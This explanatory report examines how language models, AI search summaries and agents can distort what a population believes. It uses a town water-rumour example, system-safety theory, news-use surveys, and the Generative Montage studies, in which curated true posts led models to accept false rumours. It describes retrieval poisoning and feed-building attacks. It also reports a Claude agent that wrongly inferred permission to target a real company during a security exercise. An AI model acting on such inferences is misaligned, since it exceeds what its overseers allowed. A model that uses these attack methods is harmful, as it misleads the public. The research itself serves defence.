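# How language models can distort what a population believes

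## How do language models come between the public and its sources?

A large language model (LLM) is a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. LLMs power chatbots such as ChatGPT, the summaries that search engines now place above their links, and the assistants built into social network feeds. Developers also set them up as agents, which take several steps in a row, such as searching, reading, posting or passing reports to other agents. In all these roles, LLMs stand between people and the documents, posts and reporters they would otherwise learn from.

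People's beliefs about public events have long depended on an information ecosystem, meaning the people, institutions, platforms, models and rules through which a population produces, selects and receives information. Older intermediaries show readers more of the source than chatbots do. A newspaper publishes one text for all its readers under its own name, and a search engine lists documents with their addresses. A chatbot writes a new text for each question, and the reader may never see the documents behind it. Errors in such a system could add up to systemic belief distortion, a lasting gap between what a population believes and what the available evidence supports, caused by the way information circulates.

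### The path of a claim

Suppose three residents of a town post on its local forum one morning. One writes that the tap water smells of chlorine, another writes that the primary school is closed, and the third posts a photograph of a council van at the waterworks. All three posts are true, and the water is safe. The utility has raised the chlorine dose while it cleans a main, a broken boiler has shut the school, and the van's crew has come to cut a hedge. A fourth resident asks an AI assistant whether something is wrong with the water, and the assistant answers that the town's supply is contaminated. None of the posts contains that claim. It is an unsupported inference, a conclusion that the evidence suggests but does not establish, and it would be unsupported even if the water were contaminated.

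Residents make the first selection, before any software is involved, when they choose what to post. Those whose water smells normal post nothing, and neither does the boiler engineer. The forum therefore has no record of how many households noticed no smell, and no ordinary explanation for any of the three observations. Readers can still see who wrote each post and when, and a neighbour could ask the writer a question.

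The forum is a public channel, where anyone can post and any person or machine can read. The assistant reaches it through a search system, whose operator sets the rules for ranking. For a query about trouble with the town's water, the system ranks posts that mention water or the waterworks first, with the school closure close behind because neighbours have replied to it with questions about the smell. It does not return the school's own notice about its boiler, which does not match the query. The assistant receives a handful of passages and is not told what the ranking left out.

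Operators also choose which news organisations to partner with and whether to show a summary at all. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, reports in its newsletter *How Americans followed the 2026 midterm results* (2026) that Apple has announced a partnership with more than 20 news organisations to give its assistant Siri more accurate current news. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a study from the Reuters Institute, the journalism research centre at Oxford, notes that Google disables its AI Overviews for certain news queries, particularly on breaking stories, but shows them for more contextual searches about the same events. Outsiders can interfere too. In *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) review attacks in which someone crafts a document so that a retrieval system is more likely to pick it up.

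The model then writes its summary. Through training and standing instructions, its developer has shaped how long the answer is, how confident it sounds and whether it includes links. A summary such as "Residents report problems with the water" merges three accounts into one, drops the names and times, and hides the fact that only one resident mentioned the water. Problems like these are why *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats information integrity as more than factual correctness. The paper also includes traceable sourcing, the authenticity of the people and context behind a claim, and freedom from selective distortion of partly true content.

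The reader now chooses whether to open the links. Across 27 markets, 4% of respondents told the Reuters Institute that they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. Much of that gap exists because only 9% use chatbots for news. The 4% and 9% figures imply that somewhat under half of those users click through regularly, but this is self-reported, so the true share may be lower.

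A reader who believes the answer may copy it back to the forum. If she posts a screenshot of only the sentence that matters to her, other readers won't see the links, any hedge in the next paragraph or the wording of her question. On X, users can call the assistant Grok into a thread, where its answer is public from the start. *Protecting truth in the era of AI mediation*, an opinion piece in The Strategist, describes users who post Grok's replies as objective proof when the replies suit them and attack Grok when they don't. The piece also cites an analysis that found that search engines had indexed around 370,000 Grok conversations at public addresses, so later searches can find them.

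The next search may come from an agent, such as one that compiles a regional news digest. It finds four posts where there were three, and the fourth states outright that the water is contaminated. Whoever set up the agent chose which sites it reads, but nothing on the fourth post shows that it derives from the other three. It lacks provenance, a record of where a claim came from and how it was changed along the way. An agent that counts posts will treat the copy as additional evidence.

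Months later, a developer gathers public text to train a new model. Its staff choose which sites to collect and what to filter out, and the forum thread may be included. This raises the separate problem of models learning from text that models have influenced. After training, the new model retains almost no information about the thread's author, date or web address.

### What a model has learned and what it looks up

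The assistant in the example drew on two stores of information. It acquired one in training, when a developer has the model predict each word fragment in a very large body of text from the fragments before it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the actual next fragment more probable. The parameters end up holding regularities from the text rather than a catalogue of documents, so a model cannot normally trace a claim to the page it came from. It has also learned nothing about events after the developer stopped collecting text.

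Retrieval takes place when someone asks a question. Software around the model sends a query to a search engine or database, takes some of the passages that come back, and supplies them to the model together with the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. In symbols, the system draws its answer *y* from a probability distribution

p<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*, *D*),

where *x* is the question, *D* the retrieved passages and θ the parameters that training fixed. An error can enter through *D*, when the passages are false or one-sided, or through θ, when the model has learned a misleading pattern.

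The waterworks answer depends on both *D* and θ. *D* holds three true posts, none of which contains the word "contaminated". The link to contamination comes from θ. In the text on which models train, strange smells, closed schools and official vehicles appear together in stories about contaminated water, because people rarely write about such events when they are unrelated. A model that has learned this pattern can conclude that the water is contaminated even when every passage it is given is accurate. Looking things up therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's answer stays within what its sources establish.

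The two stores also differ in how quickly people can corrupt or correct them. If the utility publishes an explanation, an assistant that runs a new search can use it once the page is in the search index, but a false association in the parameters stays until the developer retrains or modifies the model. A false page can enter the index as quickly as a correction, and Wei and colleagues point out that even a fact-checking system may reach misleading conclusions if someone has poisoned the collection it searches. False claims in training data take longer to affect a model's answers, and developers have some chance to remove them first. Xiong and colleagues mention curation pipelines that filter misinformation out of training text.

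### Errors, lies and three meanings of belief

Nobody in the town has lied. An error is a statement that is false or goes beyond its evidence, whatever happens to it afterwards. Misinformation is false or misleading information in circulation, whether or not anyone meant harm. Deliberate deception, which the literature calls disinformation, is false or misleading content that someone spreads knowingly to mislead or do damage.

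Wei and colleagues define misinformation regardless of intent, while Xiong and colleagues also record a narrower definition limited to falsehoods without harmful intent. By either definition, the assistant's answer starts as an error and becomes misinformation when residents pass it on. It would have involved deception if someone had planted the three posts to produce that answer.

A model's stated belief is the claim its answer presents as true when someone asks, along with any confidence level given. The term doesn't imply that the model has any inner conviction. Rewording the question or supplying a different handful of posts may change the answer. A person's belief is what they think is true and are prepared to act on, for instance by buying bottled water. A population's belief is a distribution, meaning the share of the town that holds the claim and how firmly they hold it.

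A model's answers, a person's beliefs and a population's beliefs are each weak evidence about the other two. Every resident who asks an assistant about the town's water could get the answer that it is contaminated while almost no one in the town believes it, because few residents ask or because most of them ring the utility. Many residents could also come to believe it from a single answer that spreads as a screenshot. Researchers can establish how a model answers a question by prompting it repeatedly. To learn how exposure changes a person's beliefs, they have to question that person before and after, and for a population they need a representative sample.

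### How many people get information this way

Pollsters have so far mostly measured people's contact with language models rather than its effect on their beliefs, and the results depend heavily on which kind of contact they ask about. For *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults in February what they ever do with chatbots. The Reuters Institute's Digital News Report (2026), based on almost 100,000 respondents in 48 markets, measures use in the past week. So does the institute's newer *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), for which YouGov surveyed 18,921 people in nine countries in August and September; ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026) gives that survey's main results. Gallup asked Americans in May how far they rely on AI tools for news, as Semafor's *Americans aren’t using AI for news, poll finds* (2026) reported. Pew also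 surveyed Americans about the US midterm elections for *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), from October, and *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results* (2026), from just after the vote.

| Contact | Respondents (all 2026) | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever read AI summaries above search results | US adults, February | 60% | Pew Research Center |
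| Came across AI in a search engine in the past week | Nine countries, August–September | 57% | ECO |
| Ever use a chatbot, for any purpose | US adults, February | 49% | Pew Research Center |
| Ever use a chatbot to search for information | US adults, February | 42% | Pew Research Center |
| Came across AI in social media or messaging apps in the past week | Nine countries, August–September | 21% | ECO |
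| Ever use a chatbot to get news | US adults, February | 13% | Pew Research Center |
| Used a chatbot for news in the past week | Digital News Report markets | 10% | Reuters Institute |
| Used generative AI for news in the past week | Nine countries, August–September | 8% | ECO |
| Use a chatbot for information about the midterms | US adults, October | 8% | Pew Research Center |
| Rely on AI tools for news a great deal or a fair amount | US adults, May | 7% | Semafor |
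| Chatbot was the main source for the midterm results | US adults, November | 1% | Pew Research Center |

More people encounter language models through summaries in ordinary search results than in any other way. Few people go to a chatbot for news, and fewer still depend on one. In the Digital News Report, only 1% name AI as their main source of news. But many more use AI for information in general. In the six countries that the nine-country survey has covered since 2024, 9% of respondents had used generative AI for news in the past week, while 38% had used it for information in general. A resident who asks AI whether the tap water is safe would probably consider that a question of fact or health, and so would not be counted among the news users.

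Deliberate use of language models for news is growing from a low base. In those six countries it rose from 3% in 2024 to 6% in 2025 and then to 9%. The Digital News Report found a rise from 7% to 10% in a year across its markets, though Press Gazette (2026) points out that the same data show no increase in the United Kingdom or the United States. Changes in question wording can easily produce larger differences than these. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, an earlier survey, found that 9% got news from chatbots often or sometimes and another 16% did so rarely. The total of 25% is higher than the 13% from February 2026, but Pew had asked a different question, so the comparison is not evidence of a fall.

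People often use chatbots to check information from other sources. Among Americans who used chatbots for election information, 71% (about 6% of all US adults) wanted to check the accuracy of things they had heard or read elsewhere. Among people who use chatbots for news, a third ask them to assess the reliability of a source. These users rely partly on the model to judge other sources. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Determining how far the answers deserve that trust requires audits of their accuracy.

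There is weaker data on assistants inside social platforms. In Pew's February survey, 14% of US adults said they ever use Meta AI, the assistant in Meta's apps, including Facebook and Instagram, and 8% said they ever use Grok. Neither figure includes people who only see replies that other users requested. The 21% in the nine-country survey comes closer to measuring that exposure, but it covers any encounter with AI in social or messaging apps, not just answers about public affairs. These platforms still matter because social and video networks have become the most widely used way to get news in the markets the Reuters Institute surveys.

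Companies report far larger numbers, but these count people who use a product for any purpose. Google's AI Mode, a form of search that answers in generated prose, passed one billion monthly active users by the second quarter of 2026, and the Gemini app had 950 million, according to company results reported in The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building* (2026). Gemini's count includes people who draft a birthday greeting as well as people who ask about the water supply. It had reached one billion by the following quarter, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. Google is also merging AI Overviews, AI Mode and traditional search into one experience, the same article notes, and pollsters will find it harder to separate people who search from people who read what a model has written. This problem already affects the midterm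 figures, in which 14% of Americans named search engines as their main source for the results. The survey does not show how many of them read a list of links and how many read a summary.

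## Why is the risk called socio-technical and not a fault in the model?

Researchers call a risk of this kind socio-technical because the harm arises from technology, people and institutions acting together, and nobody can find it by inspecting the technology alone. The label implies that a population could end up with a false belief even if every model in the system did its own job well. That claim could be wrong. If it is right, the risk could remain even after someone repaired the assistant that told a resident the town's water was contaminated when none of the three posts it had read said so.

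### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The idea comes from safety engineering. Nancy Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to a condenser. Its programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. It did this when a sensor signalled low oil in a gearbox. By coincidence, catalyst had just been added and the flow of cooling water had only begun to increase. The water stayed at its low rate, so the reactor overheated and released its contents into the atmosphere, even though every part, including the software, had worked as specified.

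Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe. Its landing legs gave off spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent, which was normal for legs of that type. The software engineers had been told that such signals would mean the probe had landed, so their software responded by shutting down the engines too early. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, in contrast to a component failure accident, where a part stops doing what its designers required.

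She also separates reliability from safety. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety is the absence of unplanned and unacceptable losses. An engineer can measure the reliability of a valve by itself, but can't tell whether it is safe without knowing the plant around it. Safety is therefore an emergent property, which means it arises from how the parts of the whole system interact.

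People are among those parts. Leveson argues that a decision can be sensible for one person's job and still be unsafe for the larger system, because its effects depend on what people in other departments decide. In the town, some residents posted nothing, the operator ranked posts about water first, and the developer kept answers short. They all had good reasons, but together their decisions left the reader with only the alarming observations.

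Where an investigator stops looking also affects what they blame. In 1995 an American Airlines jet turned towards mountains near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot typed "R" into the flight computer instead of "ROZO", which selected the wrong radio beacon. Leveson lists seven explanations for this, from the pilot's haste to charts that did not match the computer's database and the lack of a worldwide standard for these databases. Each one fully accounts for the same events. Someone investigating the water rumour could likewise stop at the model's inference, at the ranking that missed the school's notice, or at the cropped screenshot.

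### Neither accident nor misuse

Discussions of AI policy have often divided risks into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where someone uses it unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, point out that both categories focus attention on a single agent, such as a careless engineer or a malicious user, who could make harm much less likely by behaving better. They propose adding a structural perspective for cases where changing one agent's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

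One historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Yet according to a prominent but disputed account, their interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, which contributed to a war that many of them entered for defensive reasons.

Unintended false beliefs don't fit easily into the usual categories of AI risk. *We have no Science of safe AI*, a report from the European think tank CFG, summarises an expert consensus that divides AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Manipulation of public opinion comes under malicious use. The examples of systemic risk are labour market disruption, market concentration, environmental damage, and problems with privacy and intellectual property. A rumour that grew from honest posts and working software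 involves neither malice nor malfunction, and it doesn't clearly match any of the systemic examples.

What looks like a simple malfunction can also have structural causes. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look bad next to its competitors and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

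Calling a risk structural or socio-technical leaves open who should answer for it, which is partly a legal question. At Uber, identifiable people switched off a brake, and the pressures on them explain the decision but don't excuse it. Yet people often take "structural" to mean that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong, as the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah says he does in a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*.

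### Which level do evaluators test?

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) draws on Leveson to propose evaluation at three levels, with misinformation as the running example. Capability tests determine whether a system is likely to produce false statements. Human interaction tests examine whether people are misled, which depends on who uses the system and whether the product clearly labels synthetic content. Systemic impact tests look for large-scale effects, such as damage to public knowledge, which also depend on whether a society has fact-checkers and authoritative institutions. The three levels correspond closely to a model's stated belief, a person's belief and a population's belief.

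The Google DeepMind researchers (2023) also collected existing safety evaluations of generative AI and reported that 85.6% of them tested capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. The mix may have changed since then, but concern about what safety tests measure has continued. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant technical, epistemic and sociotechnical shortcomings.

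Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) makes the stronger claim that, with a few exceptions, nobody can even pose a safety question about a model without specifying where and how people will use it. For example, a phishing email may contain only an ordinary request to open a link before a deadline. The harm is in the linked page, which is not part of the model's input. They also argue that a model that refused to write anything false could still aid disinformation by accurately summarising news stories for someone who then added a misleading context. They cite research finding that true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false content did.

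Their essay is mainly about misuse, however, and they think the argument applies less strongly to other failures. Their point that a model may lack information it needs still applies to the town, where the model may lack the number of households that noticed no smell.

In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (2026), Gjergji and Enkelejda Kasneci of the Technical University of Munich extend the system-safety view to unintended failures. They describe safety as "an emergent property of the deployment stack", meaning the model together with its retrieval system, tools, interface, operators and institutions. They worry most about failures that look plausible, spread across several components, build up over time and weaken the means of correction.

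Kasneci and Kasneci divide a system's integrity into five layers: epistemic, control, temporal, organisational and ecosystem. The epistemic layer concerns whether the system represents evidence and uncertainty faithfully, and the ecosystem layer concerns whether the wider information environment stays diverse and open to inspection. A fix for one layer can harm another. For example, retrieval may improve factual accuracy but also let attackers hide instructions to the model in a web page. Kasneci and Kasneci call their article a perspective piece and do not estimate how common any of these failures are.

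### The argument in steps

Together these sources support a short argument:

1. Every component of an information ecosystem can pass its own test.
2. What the population ends up believing depends on how the components are connected, as well as on what each one does.
3. So tests of the components cannot certify what the population will believe.

The reactor and the Mars probe show that step 1 holds for machines. The town example so far illustrates it poorly, because an assistant that reports a smell as contamination fails any sensible test of faithfulness to its sources. Suppose instead that four posts report brown tap water, and the assistant answers only that four posts report brown water, with a link to each. The answer is accurate, the search system has returned relevant pages, and the forum has displayed what people wrote. But if three of the posts are unmarked copies of the fourth, readers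 can still become far too confident that something is wrong.

The easiest way to check step 2 is to keep the components the same and change a connection between them. If the forum labeled each copy with its original source, the same assistant and readers could count one report instead of four.

The connections between parts matter more in some systems than in others. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, use the sociologist Charles Perrow's distinction between tightly coupled systems, where a change in one part rapidly affects many others, and loosely coupled ones, which can absorb a mistake. They attribute the safety of air traffic control to deliberate loose coupling. Its designers divided the airspace into sectors, limited the handovers between them and kept enough distance between aircraft for controllers to correct errors in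 time. A town where everyone rang the utility before repeating a rumour would also be loosely coupled, so testing the assistant alone would be a much better guide to what residents would end up believing.

Component tests remain useful despite the conclusion in step 3, and Weidinger and colleagues call capability evaluation "critical, but insufficient". Changing a single component may also be enough to prevent a particular accident. For example, the reactor's programmers could have made the computer secure the cooling water before freezing the controls. But they would have known to do so only if someone had studied the catalyst, the cooling and the alarm rule together.

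### Four reports or one

Simple arithmetic shows why even a perfect reasoner can go wrong in the case of the brown water. Let *H* be the claim that the supply is contaminated. Before reading anything, a resident gives it odds of 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9%. Suppose a report of brown water is three times as likely if *H* is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then has her multiply the odds by 3. If several reports are independent, meaning that whether one person reports brown water depends only on whether *H* is true and not on what the others have written, she multiplies once for each:

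odds after *n* reports = (1/10) × 3<sup>*n*</sup>.

After one report, her odds that the supply is contaminated are 3 to 10, a probability of 23%. Two reports raise it to 47%, three to 73% and four to 89%. But if one resident saw brown water and three others reworded his post, the copies add no evidence, because once he had posted, they would have appeared whether or not the supply was contaminated. The probability should then stay at 23%. If she treats the four posts as independent, her estimate is 66 percentage points too high, even though each step of her calculation is correct.

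She could allow for the possibility of copying, as a good reasoner would. Suppose there are four potential witnesses, each of whom would report brown water with a probability of 60% if the supply were contaminated and 20% if it were not, which keeps the ratio at 3. Suppose also that, if there is copying, the other three always repeat what the first one posts. If she gives copying a 5% chance beforehand, four matching posts raise her estimate of the probability of contamination to 57%. If she gives it a 50% chance, they raise her estimate to only 27%, partly because four matching posts are themselves evidence of copying.

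The full record justifies a belief of 23% if the posts are copies and 89% if they come from four independent witnesses. A belief of 57% is far too high in the first case and far too low in the second, while 27% is close to correct only in the first. Because the text on the screen is the same in both cases, any rule that turns it into a degree of belief must give the same result for both, and better reasoning about that text can't produce the right belief in each.

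A reader who knew how often people copy posts could still be right on average across many topics, because she would trust copied stories too much and independently reported ones too little, and these errors would balance out. But the town has to act on this claim, and everyone who reads the same four posts and reasons as she does makes the same error.

The numbers are illustrative, not measurements from a forum. The size of the effect in practice depends on how often copied reports look separate, which the operator of a search system can measure more easily than a reader can. Kasneci and Kasneci want operators to monitor several indicators, including the share of retrieved sources that are synthetic, duplicated or of uncertain origin.

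### How much would a better model fix?

A sceptic could accept the arithmetic and still think that most real errors come from bad reasoning. On this view, the assistant in the town jumped to a conclusion, and better models will do so less often. There are good reasons for this view. Better models could stop dropping hedges, overstating confidence and drawing unsupported conclusions from accurate fragments, a failure researchers have tested directly. A better model might also notice that four posts share an odd spelling or appeared within minutes of one another, and work out that they are copies.

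Even Narayanan and Kapoor give the sceptic some support. They write that it makes sense to study the models when people rely too much on flawed ones for legal or medical advice. A resident who trusts an assistant about her tap water is more like these people than like a phisher. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an investigation in which most models often answered questions about an election incorrectly. Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

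The sceptic's strongest example may be an agent that investigates. It could find the first of the four posts, look up the school's notice about its boiler and check the utility's website. Part of its advantage over a model that reads only the results of a single search would come from better reasoning and part from access to more sources, which might have helped the old model too.

Some failures would remain even with a better model. If nobody recorded how many households had normal water, a careful model still has to guess. If someone has reworded a post and the forum has kept no trace of the original, a capable model may not be able to detect the copying. A model can also state its uncertainty perfectly but have no control over what people later leave out, such as when a resident crops the caveat out of a screenshot. Kasneci and Kasneci call it uncertainty laundering when weakly supported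 output becomes a polished document that no longer mentions the original uncertainty.

Improving a system can also change how much people trust it. Kasneci and Kasneci describe a "calibration debt", a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. Repeated good answers build trust, while serious errors may be too rare to reduce it. Leveson makes a comparable point about pressure tanks. A stronger tank bursts less often but does more damage when it bursts, because the pressure inside is higher. For an assistant, the harm from errors depends roughly on how often it is wrong multiplied by how many people believe and repeat each error. If a better model made half as many errors but three times as many people believed and repeated each one, the harm would go up by half. Kasneci and Kasneci present their curve of growing reliance as a schematic, so studies of users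 are needed to show whether anything like this is happening.

Adding another component as a safeguard doesn't always help either. Leveson reports that when NASA flight-tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, every software problem came from the system that managed the duplication. The much simpler control software worked perfectly. Dulac and colleagues rank redundancy among the least effective and most costly ways to design for safety. They prefer to remove hazards, simplify the design or loosen the connections between parts. Their evidence comes from physical engineering, so it suggests where to look for remedies in an information ecosystem but can't establish which would work.

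### Two tests of the label

A common complaint about the term "socio-technical" is that it can explain anything, since a model's defenders can blame the system for the model's errors and still credit the model when the system does well. The related term "structural" has a similar weakness. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concedes that a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important would have vague boundaries.

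The label becomes testable when someone commits in advance to what would count against it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe supply the basic idea, which is to ask whether the risk would stay the same if one agent behaved differently, but their essay gives no procedure for finding out. For belief distortion, a researcher could measure the gap between what people believe after using a system and what the full record supports, and then run two tests:

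- Improve the model and hold the channel fixed, so that the same posts reach it with the same ranking and labels.
- Hold the model fixed and improve the channel, for instance by marking copies or adding a relevant notice that the search had missed.

If a better model closes the gap while the channel stays the same, the fault was in the model, and "socio-technical" is the wrong word for the failure. If better models don't close the gap but changing the channel does, fixing the model alone would not have been enough. If neither closes it, the cause may be something else, such as what people already believed or which other media they use.

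The brown-water arithmetic shows why the two tests should be combined. Suppose that readers adopt the assistant's estimate and that three of the four posts are copies, so the evidence justifies 23%.

| Assistant | Forum hides copying | Forum marks copies |
|---|---|---|
| Counts every post and ignores labels | 89% | 89% |
| Gives copying a 5% chance and reads labels | 57% | 23% |

Marking the copies has no effect if the assistant ignores the marks. Replacing the assistant alone helps, but leaves readers 34 points too high. Only the two changes together bring them to 23%. A researcher who tested the marks only with the weaker assistant would wrongly conclude that the channel didn't matter. Testing both assistants with and without the marks avoids that mistake. It also identifies the failures that are socio-technical in the strictest sense, because repairing only the model or only the channel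 isn't enough to fix them.

The tests also need cases in which the four reports are independent. Without them, an assistant that always treated the reports as copies would get a perfect score, but it would wrongly dismiss four independent witnesses when it met them in use. The researcher also has to question people as well as models, because the table's assumption that readers adopt the assistant's estimate may be false.

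In a laboratory, researchers can fairly easily swap the model while keeping the posts and their ranking the same. Outsiders can rarely do this on a live service. A company can change its model, ranking and page layout in the same month, and a researcher who sees users' beliefs shift afterwards can't tell which change was responsible.

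## Can true statements lead a language model to a false conclusion?

Researchers can deliberately provoke the kind of error the town's assistant made when it read three true posts and reported contaminated water. For *Lying with Truths*, which appeared in January, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built feeds of accurate posts about real news events and measured how often language models accepted a rumour after reading them. In November, the same five researchers and a sixth followed up with *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), which reuses the January results and adds experiments on why models accept the rumours.

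### Local truth and the global lie

The January paper calls a fragment, such as a post or a log entry, locally true if it agrees with what actually happened. With *e* for the fragment and *G* for the true state of the world, this means

P(*e* | *G*) = 1.

A set of fragments *E* is a global lie if it leads a reader to believe a false hypothesis *H*<sub>f</sub> more strongly than the true one, *H*<sub>r</sub>:

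P(*H*<sub>f</sub> | *E*) > P(*H*<sub>r</sub> | *E*).

The attack searches for feeds that meet both conditions. Whether a feed meets the second condition depends on the model reading it, so the same feed can be a global lie for one model but not another.

Selection alone can lead a reader from true statements to a false conclusion. Suppose the town's forum holds 1,000 true posts. Posts that hint at contamination, such as complaints about a smell, make up 3% of them if the water is contaminated and 1% if it is clean. A reader who thinks there is a 9% chance of contamination sees seven such posts and takes them for a random sample. She triples her odds for each post, multiplying them by 2,187 in total, which raises her probability to 99.5%. But someone searching the forum for seven such posts to show her would find them about 87% of the time if the water were clean and almost always if it were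 contaminated. Her odds should therefore rise by a factor of only 1.15, which takes her probability from 9% to 10%. These numbers are invented, but the researchers also had far more material than they needed. For one event they could draw on 1,814 items, and their feeds for it averaged seven posts.

The two papers are mostly about a further step, in which the reader supplies a connection between the selected posts. In statistics, a curve overfits when it follows accidental features of the data. Narrative overfitting is a model's tendency to accept a link between true fragments because the link makes a coherent story.

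One published example concerns a rumour that Ahmed Merabet, a police officer killed in the 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo, was the first victim. The posts placed him near the building as the attack began, described him as the first to confront the attackers, and later reported his death. Given these posts, a model answered, with a stated confidence of 0.92, that the rumour was true because the timeline showed he was the first casualty. But Hu and colleagues note that the attackers had already killed journalists inside the building. The model had wrongly inferred the order of deaths from his early appearance in the posts.

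The researchers named their procedure Generative Montage, after the film technique of creating meaning by putting shots side by side. In the Kuleshov effect, viewers read different emotions into the same neutral face depending on the images around it. People also deceive one another with true statements, which psychologists call paltering. Neither study showed its feeds to people, so we can't tell from the results whether models are more prone to this error than human readers.

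A model can also draw a false conclusion from true evidence that nobody has arranged. Hu and colleagues cite an incident reported by Anthropic, which develops Claude. A Claude agent in a security exercise inferred that a real company was part of the exercise because its name resembled the fictional target's and its systems were accessible from the exercise network. Neither fact established that the agent had permission to target the company.

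### What the models read and how they answered

The rumours come from PHEME, a collection of Twitter conversations about news events. *All-in-one* (2018), an earlier study of rumour verification, describes each conversation as a tweet that conveys a rumour, followed by a tree of replies. The Liverpool-led team used six events: the Charlie Hebdo attack, the siege of a Sydney café, the protests in Ferguson, a shooting in Ottawa, the crash of a Germanwings airliner and a period when Vladimir Putin disappeared from public view. They took 4,950 items of evidence from conversations labelled true or non-rumour, and 1,090 target rumours from those labelled false or unverified.

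For each target, copies of GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, selected true material and turned it into a short feed that made the rumour seem plausible without presenting it as fact. The model also checked the posts against the source records before they appeared under separate simulated accounts.

Another model, which the papers call the victim or analyst, read the feed without seeing the rumour. It reported what it took to be the central claim, with its reasons and a confidence between 0 and 1. The researchers then showed it the rumour and asked for a verdict. They ran this five times per target with each of 14 models. The acceptance rate is the share of all runs in which the model endorsed the rumour.

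| Model family | Acceptance rates |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku, oldest to newest | 3: 91.5%; 3.5: 76.7%; 4.5: 42.4% |
| GPT-4o, smaller to larger | mini: 83.1%; full: 77.4% |
| GPT-4.1, smallest to largest | nano: 85.5%; mini: 72.7%; full: 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5, by billions of parameters | 3: 55.4%; 7: 67.1%; 14: 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, by billions of parameters | 1.5: 71.6%; 7: 79.2%; 14: 76.8% |

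The eight proprietary models accepted 74.4% of the rumours on average. The six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, accepted 70.3%. The January paper gives 70.6% for the open-weight models, but their individual rates average to the later figure of 70.3%. Rates also varied by event, with proprietary models accepting 81.4% of the Ottawa rumours and 51.8% of those about Putin.

These rates probably rest on far fewer than 1,090 different claims. For Putin's disappearance, all five GPT models' rates are multiples of one thirtieth. Six targets with five runs each would produce that pattern, but the data set lists 126 targets for the event. By the same arithmetic, there would be 35 targets for Charlie Hebdo, 33 for Sydney, 40 for Ferguson, 33 for Ottawa and 11 for Germanwings. The six events total 158 targets, which is the number of rumours that the November paper uses in other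 experiments after removing duplicates. Neither paper says that the main results use this smaller set. If they do, the sampling error on a typical model's rate could be as much as 7 percentage points either way, which is still small compared with the 49-point gap between the most and least accepting models.

The papers also stress the models' high confidence. In 56 of the 84 combinations of model and event, the model accepted the rumour and reported a confidence of 0.8 or more in at least half of the runs. But that confidence was about the central claim the model had found for itself, and the model reported it before seeing the rumour. A model could report high confidence that an attack had taken place and then accept, with much less certainty, that Merabet was the first to die.

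### A vote and a judge

The researchers then tried two ways of reviewing the verdicts. In the first, a rumour passed if at least three of the five runs had accepted it. Between 59.6% and 75.0% of rumours passed, depending on the model family. In the second, another model judged each rumour after reading the feed and all five reports, including their reasons and confidence. It accepted between 57.7% and 69.5% of rumours.

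Reading the original posts therefore helped the judge only modestly. But the judge was the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, which had accepted 76.8% of the rumours when it served as an analyst. The test shows that a small model with the same weakness is a poor reviewer, but it provides little evidence about how a more capable model or a human editor would do. Hu and colleagues compare the vote to Community Notes, the system in which X users add context to posts. People who write these notes can consult other sources, while the five runs all read the same feed, so their agreement could add little evidence.

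*Lying with Truths* also asserts a limit in which belief in the false hypothesis approaches certainty as agents publish their conclusions and others read them. The paper does not derive this limit. Its experiment has only one round of review, so it measures whether an error gets past a single check, but not whether the error would keep growing.

### Which posts carry the belief?

In November the researchers looked inside the feeds. They used 223 attack feeds on 37 rumours and six small open-weight models, whose answer probabilities they could read directly. They expressed a model's belief as log-odds:

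*m* = ln [P(TRUE) / P(FALSE)].

A post's belief pull is the change in *m* when the model sees only that post instead of no post. For each feed and model, the post with the strongest pull was deleted, and the result was compared with that of deleting another post at random.

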